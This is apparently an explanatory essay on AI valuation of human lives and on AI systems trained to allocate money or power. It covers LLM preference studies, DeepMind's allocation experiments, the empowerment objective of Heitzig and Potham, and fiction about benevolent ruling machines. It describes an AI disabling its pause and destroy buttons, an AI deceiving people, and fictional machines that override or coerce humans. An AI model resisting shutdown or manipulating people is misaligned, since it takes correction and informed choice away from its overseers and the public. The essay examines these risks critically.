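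Another criticism, from a reader who re-ran the published code, is that the models might have been comparing two pieces of news, not choosing whom to save. News that an American has recovered from malaria is less welcome than the same news about a Nigerian, because it suggests that malaria has reached America. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less. When the reader rewrote the options so that each one stated who would die as well as who would live, the gaps between countries and religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much smaller.

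Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare news against a normal state of affairs, and that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the malaria problem doesn't arise. Adding that the patients "would otherwise die" had made little difference in his own tests. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* also quotes him as saying that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the values models show without and with reasoning to a person's quick and slow thinking. The October 2025 replication, including its most alarming ratios, used only answers given without reasoning, because reasoning would have cost about a hundred times as much.

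In ordinary use, a model also has a task to do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but finer comparisons did, and those between human lives in different regions were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times as high. These are ratios of utilities, so they aren't directly comparable with "ten lives to one". For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do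 so for any region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models which of two countries had, for example, better vibes or cooler people. All five models leaned more towards rich countries when they had no task than on average across the five contexts. A bare question is therefore a somewhat unusual context in itself, and the earlier exchange rates all came from bare questions.

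### Whether the rankings affect what models do

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models act on these rankings by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would rescue from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the questions were hypothetical, so the answers are still stated preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models produce better work when it would help bring about an outcome they rank highly. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. In one version, the outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking, such as saving people of a nationality it rated highly. In the other, it was near the bottom. Other models then compared the two pieces without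 knowing which was which. Over 8,400 comparisons, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The judges could detect differences in effort. Urging a model to do its best produced work that won 77% of the time. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the model's work won only about 40% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. So the models responded to the consequences of winning, but not to their own rankings of nationalities and religions.

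This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate models the way money or ambition motivates people, but it is weaker evidence about favouritism. A hospital clerk may type every patient's letter with equal care and still put her friends at the top of the waiting list. Zhou and Ackerman tested only the equivalent of the typing, which is how well models do a task. Some results on giving suggest that preferences do affect behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it.

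In general, models' stated values are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values ten models reported with their choices in realistic dilemmas and found an average correlation of only 0.32, not much below the 0.41 for 47 human participants. An exchange rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do, and so is a stated commitment to equality.

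### Who gets the kidney

Organ allocation is closer to real selection, because a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human judgement. The patients differed in age (18 to 90), how much they drank before diagnosis, and how many relatives depended on them. Each model completed the set 60 times.

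The models mostly matched the human majority on age and drinking, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices differed from each other on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when the patients were otherwise alike, but departed from human choices when age or drinking differed too. Having children could therefore improve or reduce a patient's chances of being chosen, depending on which model a hospital used.

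The models were also far more uniform than people. Human respondents went against their own majority in 17.3% of answers, while the models' rates ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). If a different respondent decided each case, the less favoured patient would get about one kidney in six, compared with about one in 400 if Llama 3.3 decided. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues gave the models the option of leaving the decision to chance, which they rarely chose. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models more likely to do so, though they still didn't match people's uncertainty.

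Uniformity is partly a virtue, because it treats similar patients alike and keeps one person's odd opinion from deciding who gets a kidney. It also means that a 70-year-old who is passed over once will probably be passed over every time. Asking a different model might not help much, because the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* made almost identical choices across 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair.

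Human answers are also an imperfect standard. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of how models reason about healthcare, notes that people disagree widely about how to allocate kidneys and are inconsistent in their own answers. Dickerson and colleagues present their cases as a way to study values, not as hospital policy. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) declines to endorse using language models for real organ decisions.

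### What carries over to a superintelligence

These experiments lend credibility to the worry that a future superintelligence could come to favour some people without anyone intending it. It is hard to believe that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to value one Nigerian life as much as 20 American lives, or that Anthropic wanted Claude to rank people by the politeness of their label. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences come from the huge, overlapping collections of text that companies use to train their models. If so, several companies could build the same bias into their systems without knowing it.

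Which groups a superintelligence would favour is hard to predict from current models. Within a year, models from different companies had variously ranked Nigerians, Pakistanis and Americans highest, and a change of wording could shrink the gaps or reorder the groups. Findings on how preferences change with capability also conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, that these are more similar across models, and that the models are less likely to accept changes to them. Trhlik and colleagues found that, among five models, preferences varied most with context in the most capable model and least in the smallest. If reasoning continues to bring exchange rates closer to 1, a superintelligence that thought carefully might have hardly any bias of this kind, but it could also reach a different hierarchy and defend it well.

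Developers can deliberately change how a model weighs people's lives, which again raises the question of whose values they should use. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to choose each outcome about as often as the members of a simulated citizens' assembly did, and its agreement with the assembly's majority votes rose from 73% to 91%. The simulated citizens were based on American census data, so the assembly did not represent people living in other countries. Other researchers train systems specifically to share resources fairly.

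An exchange rate also matters only when an AI can't help everyone. Apart from odd results like GPT-5 Nano's, the models preferred saving more people to saving fewer, whatever their group. A model that would let 20 Americans die to save one Nigerian would still rather save all 21. If a superintelligence had such preferences and a cure for ageing that cost almost nothing to copy, it would have no reason to leave the Americans out. They would be in danger if the cure were scarce, or if someone else had decided to restrict the supply.

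## AI systems trained to share money or power among people

GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities was unintended, but developers can also deliberately train an AI to divide things among people. They first have to decide what counts as a good division and express it as a number that training can increase. To train an AI to share out money, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used votes from the people who received it. A 2026 proposal would instead use a measure of human power that gives the most weight to people who have little power.

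The result depends heavily on which number the AI is trained to maximise. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system called the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality. It taxed extra income at more than 50% at every income level, and at up to 80% for people on low incomes. Few real electorates would vote for such a scheme, even though it paid the revenue back in equal shares and both of its goals sound desirable.

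### An AI that had to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI to share out money in an investment game for four players. In some games, every player receives 10 coins each round. In the others, one player receives 10 and the other three receive 2, 4, 6 or 8 each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a payout rule then divides it among the players.

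Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three others. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of his 10 coins, two others each put in all 4 of theirs, and the last keeps all 4 of hers. The fund grows from 13 coins to 20.8. The table gives each player's final total, including the coins they kept.

| Player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player, puts in 5 of 10 | 10.2 | 13 | 9.2 |
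| Two poorer players, each put in 4 of 4 | 5.2 each | 6.4 each | 8.3 each |
| Free rider, puts in 0 of 4 | 9.2 | 4 | 4 |

The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally, so the free rider does much better than the players who gave everything. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60%. Players no longer gain by holding back, but the rich player stays far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to what fraction of their own coins each player put in. This benefits the poorer players, but the rich player would have been better off keeping his 10 coins.

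In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player's contributions did not change. A popular rule therefore had to discourage free riding, keep the poorer players from falling far behind, and keep the rich player contributing.

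Training an AI on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the play of about 4,000 earlier participants. Each simulated player tended to vote for whichever rule had paid it more relative to its starting coins, because this had best predicted real people's votes. The AI then adjusted its rule over many simulated games to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival.

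The researchers next tested the finished rule on new people. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically. The first three experiments involved 4,776 people in Britain and the United States. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and about 54% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

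The AI's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came mostly from the more equal games. The table of votes in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), shows that the AI won 64.5% when everyone started with 10 coins but only 43.5% when the three poorer players started with 2. When Koster and colleagues pooled the two most unequal settings, they found no reliable difference between the rules.

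Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Someone with 4 coins could reach that threshold by contributing 2, while the rich player had to contribute about 5. The AI had no memory of earlier rounds, so a free rider who contributed enough in the next round was paid like anyone else.

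Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to referee in the AI's place and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In a fourth experiment with 244 new players, the AI's rule beat these human referees with 62.4% of the vote. The referees were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

In the game, a player who keeps her coins is only trying to earn more, but in a real society she might need the money to pay for medicine, and the rule would still punish her. Applying the rule also requires knowing what each person could have contributed. This is simple when the experimenter hands out the coins, but in a real society someone would have to calculate half of a retired bus driver's means and decide what to expect of a six-month-old.

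### Who lost access to the common pool

In a later experiment, the group trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings rather than votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, the AI offers each player some units, and the player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If it runs out, the game ends.

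The researchers again compared the AI with simple rules. One offered everyone the same amount, and another made offers in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round. A third mixed the two equally. In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 under each rule. Games lasted up to 40 rounds. The last column of the table gives the Gini coefficient of players' earnings.

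| Rule | Games with anyone still receiving offers at the end | Games with all four still receiving offers | Inequality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round. They then had nothing to return, so a single selfish or careless decision shut them out permanently. Often only one player was left, with the whole pool. The equal rule did not exclude individual players, but free riding usually emptied the pool, so nobody received anything.

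The AI also shut people out, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, apparently to get them to contribute again. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned far more in total under the AI than under any of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule. But the AI was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping people included. Almost two-thirds of its games failed to reach the end with all four players.

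Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that worked in much the same way. If *R* is the size of the pool, each player's offer is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (her share of what the group returned last round), where *w* = (*R*/200)^22.

The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional unless the pool is nearly full. Someone who returned nothing last round is offered 50 units if the pool holds 200, about 15 at 190, 4 at 180 and less than a tenth of a unit at 150. Players could return only whole units, so at 150 she would stay out until the pool recovered, which depends on the other players.

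A retrained version of the AI earned players more than this simpler rule, but the simpler rule shared the earnings more equally. Players also judged it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. Some of this preference may be due to the instructions, which explained how the simpler rule worked but stated only the AI's aim.

Shutting out uncooperative people may not be necessary. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to recommend who should be connected to whom in a cooperation game. The AI learned a conciliatory approach to uncooperative players, whereas earlier strategies had separated them from the rest. By the end, people in its groups cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed.

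### How a popular rule can fail a minority

In the investment game, three poorer players could always outvote the rich one. Koster and colleagues showed a possible result of this when they trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When starting funds were unequal, this AI paid the money mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out as well. In a vote among 736 people, 57% preferred the original AI's rule.

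The rich player was outnumbered, but the others needed his coins. Suppose instead that three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 51.2 coins, and the libertarian rule gives the three richer players 16 each and the poor one 3.2. Under a rule that paid her nothing, the others would get about 17 each while she kept contributing and 16 each once she stopped, so they would lose nothing by excluding her. People whose work machines could do more cheaply would be in her position.

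Koster and colleagues didn't test this case. They chose starting funds that resembled real income distributions, in which poorer people outnumber richer ones. They acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority" if people used it more generally.

The AI was trained to maximise the expected number of votes, which can also lead it to give up on some voters. Suppose one rule has a 90% chance of winning each of three players' votes and a 10% chance of winning the fourth's, while another has a 65% chance of winning each of the four. The AI would prefer the first rule, which has an expected 2.8 votes against 2.6 for the second, even though it has a 90% chance of losing the fourth player's vote.

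There is only weak evidence that the other voters would protect her out of fairness. Players' votes depended far more on which rule they thought would benefit them than on which they thought was fairer, according to questions they answered just after voting. When they voted, they also knew whether they were rich or poor, unlike participants in experiments that hide this information.

The researchers suggest protecting minorities, much as laws do, by changing the AI's goal. This could work, but somebody would have to choose whom to protect and how strongly, and a majority might vote against the choice. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. The players in the investment game never discussed the rules, proposed their own or decided who should have a vote. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected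 people to decide whether to adopt anything an AI designs.

### Making human power the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that would try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide variety of goals. They took the idea partly from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. The AI would need a model of how the world works and of how people would act given different goals, but unlike an AI following coherent extrapolated volition, it wouldn't need to work out what anyone wants. So far, Heitzig and Potham have offered proofs and small worked cases and left tests for later.

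The calculation has four steps. The first measures how able a person *h* is to reach one particular goal from the present state of the world, *s*. This ability, *C*, is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is

*C*(*s*) = *γ*ₕ × E[*C*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, E means the expected value, and *γ*ₕ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a goal count for less the longer the person has to wait for it. If the world reaches a final state without the goal being met, *C* is 0.

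The second step combines all the goals the person might have:

*I*ₕ = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*.

Here *I*ₕ is the person's power in bits, the sum Σ runs over her possible goals, and *ζ* is a number above 1 that gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting *ζ* to 2. If we ignore delays, someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of eight goals she chooses has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she had only a 50% chance of reaching each one, the sum would be 8 × 0.5² = 2 and she would have 1 bit, the same as someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals she chooses.

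The third step adds power across people:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*ₕ).

This sum runs over everyone, and *ξ*, which must be positive, sets how strongly the AI dislikes inequality. The fourth step covers the future:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ *γ*ᵣ^(*u* − *t*) × 2^(−*ηP*ᵤ))^*ρ*].

Now the sum runs over the present time *t* and every later time *u*, and *P*ᵤ is the value of *P* at time *u*. The AI's own discount factor, *γ*ᵣ, lies between 0 and 1. Two more positive numbers affect its choices: *η* sets how strongly it avoids uneven power over time, and *ρ* sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. The AI favours actions that lead to a higher *L*, but doesn't always choose the action with the highest *L*. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might sacrifice those.

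### A tenant and her landlord

Suppose the world contains only two people, a tenant who can reach two goals for certain and a landlord who can reach eight. The tenant has 1 bit and the landlord has 3. With *ξ* = 1, the term 2^(−*I*ₕ) is one divided by the number of goals a person can reach, so *P* = −log₂(1/2 + 1/8), or about 0.68.

| Change | Tenant's goals | Landlord's goals | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
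| None | 2 | 8 | 0.68 |
| Landlord's goals double | 2 | 16 | 0.83 |
| Landlord gains unlimited power | 2 | unlimited | 1 |
| Tenant gains two goals and landlord loses four | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tenant's goals double | 4 | 8 | 1.42 |

Doubling the tenant's two goals raises *P* more than giving the landlord unlimited power. Her term in the sum is 1/2 and his is 1/8, so most of the sum would remain even if his term disappeared. The AI would also take four goals from the landlord to give the tenant two, even though this would leave them with fewer goals in total.

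How much the AI would take from the landlord depends on *ξ*. Suppose the landlord had to lose five goals for the tenant to gain one, which would leave them with three each. With *ξ* = 1, the sum would rise from 0.625 to 0.667, so *P* would fall and the AI would not make the transfer. With *ξ* = 2, the sum would fall from about 0.27 to 0.22, so the AI would make it. The builders would choose *ξ* without a vote from the tenant or the landlord.

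The value of *ξ* also determines how well a minority is protected. Suppose everyone has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* other people can justify taking away one person's last bit if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. With *ξ* = 1, this protects her against only one other person. The AI would reduce her from two reachable goals to one if that gave two others more than four reachable goals each. Protecting her against eight billion people would require a *ξ* of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme but defend it as a form of minimal individual rights.

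The formula doesn't include people's names or nationalities, so the AI would have no direct reason to rank a Nigerian above an American. It would generally divide money equally between two people if each extra pound added about as much power as the last, or less. But it would not split something that is useless in halves, such as a single dose of a cure. If two patients were alike in every way that affected the calculation, the AI would be equally likely to choose either. The language models that allocated kidneys, by contrast, rarely left the choice to chance.

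Later gains don't easily make up for losing power now. For example, when *η* and *ρ* are 1 and *γ*ᵣ is 0.9, a future in which *P* is 1 in both of two periods gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. If *P* is instead 0 in the first period and 2 in the second, the sum is 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225. A smaller sum means a higher *L*, so the AI would choose the future in which *P* stays at 1.

### Side effects

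Besides redistributing power between people and over time, the AI might manipulate what people believe about one another. Heitzig and Potham list both as side effects. For example, two neighbours might share a well during a drought, each willing to save water only if the other does. If the AI expected both to waste it, it might tell each that the other was saving water. The well would last longer and both would be able to reach more goals, but they would be acting on a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts.

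The AI might also refuse to be paused. In a small model, it can enable or disable one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. A working pause button gives people 1 bit of power, because they can choose whether to press it. While the AI is paused, they lose the *d* bits that its help is worth. If people have plenty of power to begin with and the AI barely discounts the future, it leaves the pause button working when roughly

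*p* × *d* < 1,

where *p* is the probability that people will pause it whenever they can. In a simulation where its help was worth 10 bits, the AI disabled the pause button if this probability was above about one in eleven. It also disabled the destroy button unless people were very unlikely to press it, because the loss of its help would be permanent.

By this approximation, a more useful AI would be harder to pause. If its help were worth 100 bits, it would accept being paused only about 1% of the time. Yet people may want to pause a powerful AI because they think it has misjudged how helpful it is.

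Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because the AI produces them only when they increase human power as *L* measures it. This defence assumes that *L* measures human power correctly, which someone trying to pause the AI might doubt. They also warn that the AI could gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

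Some effects look more welcome. The AI would have a reason to keep binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order before acting on it. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time and care only slightly less about later results than about sooner ones, the AI asks for confirmation once.

It would also limit people's choices to avoid overwhelming them, which is less obviously good for their freedom. In another of the models, the best number of options is about (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where *e* is about 2.718 and *β* measures how reliably a person picks the option that serves her goal. With *ζ* = 2, someone with a *β* of 3 would get about 19 options and someone with a *β* of 1 about two. An AI that underestimated the bus driver's judgement could therefore take away most of her choices while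 believing it was giving her more power.

The formula also has strange implications for who should exist. Every person with limited power adds a positive term to the sum, so an additional person lowers *P* unless their arrival helps others enough. The basic model has a fixed set of people, but if the AI stopped counting people when they died, the death of someone with little power could raise its score. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population ethics and who counts as human, but don't try to resolve them.

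They don't discuss elections either, and the formula seems to undervalue them. Suppose a town of a million people votes on whether to build a dam. One person's vote will almost never decide the result, and the formula averages over everything her neighbours might want, so the result is close to a coin toss for her. With *ζ* = 2, each outcome contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to her sum. The total is 0.5, which gives her log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. If the AI announces that it will build the dam whatever anyone says, one outcome contributes 1 and the other 0, which gives her log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The same is true for every voter, so the AI would score higher by deciding for them.

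A footnote in the paper suggests that measuring the power of groups as well as individuals might fix this. As a group, the town can choose either outcome for certain, so it has 1 bit of power, which it would lose if the AI made the decision.

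## The Culture and other societies run by benevolent machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described a fictional civilisation called the Culture in ten books between 1987 and 2012. In the Culture, the town could hold its vote on the dam, and machines far more intelligent than any human would carry out the result, as they carry out almost everything else. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how such a society is supposed to work. Because Banks chose to make the machines kind, his books can't show how a real superintelligence would behave, but they do show how much besides kindness is needed before people under one could be free.

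### Who decides what

The Culture is a loose federation of about 30 trillion people. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that can each hold perhaps 50 billion people. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and many of the Orbitals. A ship doesn't need the humans aboard, whose status Banks describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

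The Culture has no money because almost nothing needs to be rationed. Energy and raw materials are practically unlimited, and machines too simple to be conscious do the work. People who would enjoy supervising a factory can do so, and the Culture adjusts the amount of supervision to the number who want to.

The Culture has no laws either, only manners. Nobody has much reason to steal. People stop inviting a boor to parties and may write sarcastic articles about him on the network. The Culture offers murderers treatment and assigns each one a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. People who want to rule an empire can usually do so in a game.

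Banks didn't think abundance alone would make people behave this well. In 2008 a reader asked him what humanity would need before it could become like the Culture, and he guessed that it would have to modify itself genetically (Norman, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, a doctoral thesis on the series). So the Culture's lack of laws depends on altered humans as well as benevolent machines.

In the Culture, anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time, and everyone, human or machine, who has a reasonable claim to be affected gets one vote. A Hub, the AI at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers, and the Culture tries to give people less access to power the more they want it.

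Norman describes one such vote in the novel *Look to Windward* (2000). A man called Bregan Latrey wanted to build a cable-car system across a wilderness. The Hub thought the land should stay wild and refused to build it, but gave him the design time and manufacturing capacity to build it himself. Opponents began undoing his work. A long series of votes followed, some of them about who should be allowed to vote, and in the end everyone on the Orbital could take part. Latrey won permission to finish, provided he never did the same thing elsewhere.

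The Hub didn't get its way, so the vote had a real effect. But the Hub accepted the result voluntarily, and no human could have forced it to. People have less say on a ship. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen if people suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

People can also register discontent without voting. Anyone in the Culture can change sex at will, over about a year. If life were better for one sex, more and more people would change to it, and everyone would see that something was unfair. People can also release drugs into their own blood whenever they like, so a population that spent most of its time intoxicated would be a sign that ordinary life had gone wrong. These signals are harder to fake than survey answers, although somebody still has to act on them.

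### How people leave

Citizens can renounce the Culture and move to another civilisation, but they lose its technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other societies, supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. It may also interfere later.

Whole communities can leave too. Before a war with the Idiran empire, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and split off, and much of it never came back. Banks thought such independence came naturally in space, where a self-sufficient ship can fly away from a government it dislikes.

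But the Mind flies the ship, so if the passengers want to go and the Mind wants to stay, they need another ship, and probably another Mind willing to take them. The freedom to break away therefore belongs mainly to the Minds, and humans share it as long as some Mind agrees with them. This is a weakness in treating exit as a design principle for societies that an AI runs.

### What the Minds keep to themselves

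The Minds can watch every part of the Culture's habitats at all times. They mostly use this surveillance to keep people safe, though Norman points out that the same system could support a repressive regime. Citizens can look up almost anything on a public network except what is inside a Mind. The Culture considers a Mind's memory as private as a human brain.

The Culture's ban on reading anyone else's thoughts has unequal effects, because a Mind's private thoughts may include plans for overthrowing a foreign government, while a bus driver's are about her own life. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Contact's espionage section hides the existence of a brutal empire called Azad from most citizens, so they can't use their right to call a vote on what to do about it. The section reveals the details bit by bit to Gurgeh, a famous games player, to persuade him to go there on a mission.

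If the Minds decide which questions people know enough to ask, people lose much of their collective self-government, even if the ballot is fair and, as in this story, nobody lies about how votes work.

### Why the Culture leaves Earth alone

The Culture is one of many civilisations in Banks's galaxy, as The New Atlantis (2009) notes, and it doesn't share its way of life with all of them. It rarely encourages immigration, which it thinks looks too much like colonialism and could drain other societies of their best people. Outsiders may join if there is a particularly good reason and Contact expects nobody else to be upset. Someone on another planet who is dying of a disease the Culture could cure may therefore be unable to join.

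In the novella *The State of the Art* (1989), the people left out of the Culture are those of Earth. A Contact ship called the *Arbitrary* secretly studies the planet in 1977, and its crew argue about what to do. Diziet Sma wants the Culture to reveal itself and help before humans destroy themselves. Li, who has become a *Star Trek* fan, runs for captain on a promise to destroy Earth, which he finds silly and boring. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 4* describes his campaign dinner, where he serves dishes grown from the cells of Idi Amin and Richard Nixon. A third crew member, Linter, has his enhancements removed to live on Earth as an ordinary man, and is murdered there.

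The Mind in charge decides to leave Earth alone as part of a control group. The Culture intervenes in many other societies, and to find out whether this helps, it needs to compare them with some it has left alone.

This is a better reason than it may sound. Suppose the Culture will intervene on 1,000 planets and make things worse on 100 of them. If studying Earth without helping it taught the Culture enough to reduce that number to 90, ten other planets would avoid that harm.

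But the argument gets weaker as the Culture learns more. Banks defended its interventions by saying it could prove statistically that they were right. If it already has that proof, people on Earth are dying for a little extra precision, and if it doesn't, it has less reason to be so confident elsewhere. Doctors running a trial can face the same problem, but they normally get patients' consent first and stop withholding a treatment once it has clearly worked.

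The Mind leaves humans out because they are more useful to its research that way. It doesn't dislike them or want their planet. A lack of resources can't be the reason either, because Earth had a little over four billion people in 1977 and the Culture had about 7,000 citizens for each of them. An AI that wants to help everyone in the long run could therefore still favour some people over others. For example, if it had a cure for ageing, it might withhold it from one country for 50 years to learn about the side effects, and many people there would die in the meantime.

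The people of Earth also have no say. Within the Culture, everyone affected by a decision can vote on it, but Earth's four billion people don't know that a ship has come.

### Protection from every risk

In Jack Williamson's novella *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines called humanoids help everyone they can reach, whether or not people want help. Their directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They offer their services free, and soon put a man named Underhill, who sells robots, out of business. The humanoids turn out to put guarding people ahead of obeying them. They forbid people to drive or do anything else that might hurt them, and operate on the brains of those who resist.

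Sledge invented the humanoids after his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He wanted to prevent anything like it from happening again, and made sure nobody could tamper with them. He tries to stop them but fails, and they operate on him too. Afterwards he says he is happy. Underhill goes home and sits with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

If all that matters is that nobody is left out, the humanoids do better than the Culture. They would never have used Earth as a control group, as the Culture did. But people in the Culture can make choices that the humanoids would forbid. For example, most choose to die after 350 to 400 years, although they could live indefinitely.

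An AI could become more protective of people without being as extreme as the humanoids. Suppose a drive in the mountains carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. That risk shortens expected life by about 21 minutes for someone with 40 years left, and by about 12 hours for someone with 1,400 years left. An AI that tried to maximise years of life would therefore have more reason to stop people from driving there once it had cured ageing, unless it also gave some weight to their wanting to go.

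Asking people whether they were satisfied wouldn't expose the problem either, since Sledge presumably means it when he says he is happy.

### Max Tegmark's ruling AIs

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sets out 12 possible futures after advanced AI arrives. In four of them, a superintelligence rules or polices people.

| Scenario | What the AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
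| Benevolent dictator | Runs society openly, under strict rules, for people's benefit | Which kind of community to live in, but not who rules |
| Protector god | Helps in secret and lets people feel in control | A great deal, as far as they can tell |
| Gatekeeper | Prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Nearly everything else |
| Zookeeper | Keeps some humans alive for its own purposes | Very little |

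The Culture resembles the benevolent dictatorship, except that it has many Minds instead of one ruler and its citizens can vote. The humanoids are hard to classify because they mean well, like the dictator, but the people in their care live much like animals in a zoo.

Only the zookeeper openly keeps some humans and not others, but the protector god would also have to choose whom to save. It could secretly prevent a nuclear war by causing a fault in a missile, but if it cured everyone of ageing overnight, people would know it existed. To stay hidden, it would have to let some people die when it could have saved them, and their relatives would believe that nobody could have done anything.

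The gatekeeper leaves people with much more self-government, but it holds back technology to prevent a rival, so there might be no cure for ageing. People who care most about making their own decisions may prefer the gatekeeper to the benevolent dictator, though people who are already old may not.

### Would a friendly superintelligence still be our master?

The argument Sparrow takes from Pettit implies that people in any of these societies are unfree if the ruling AI could stop treating them kindly and they could do nothing about it.

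He also expects this dependence to make people try to please the AI, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. Worrying about its reaction would make it harder for them to plan. Pettit's test of a free society is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and nobody could do that with a superintelligence. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet", and Elon Musk has used the same image. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which humanity should accept that position, but he regards it as a threat.

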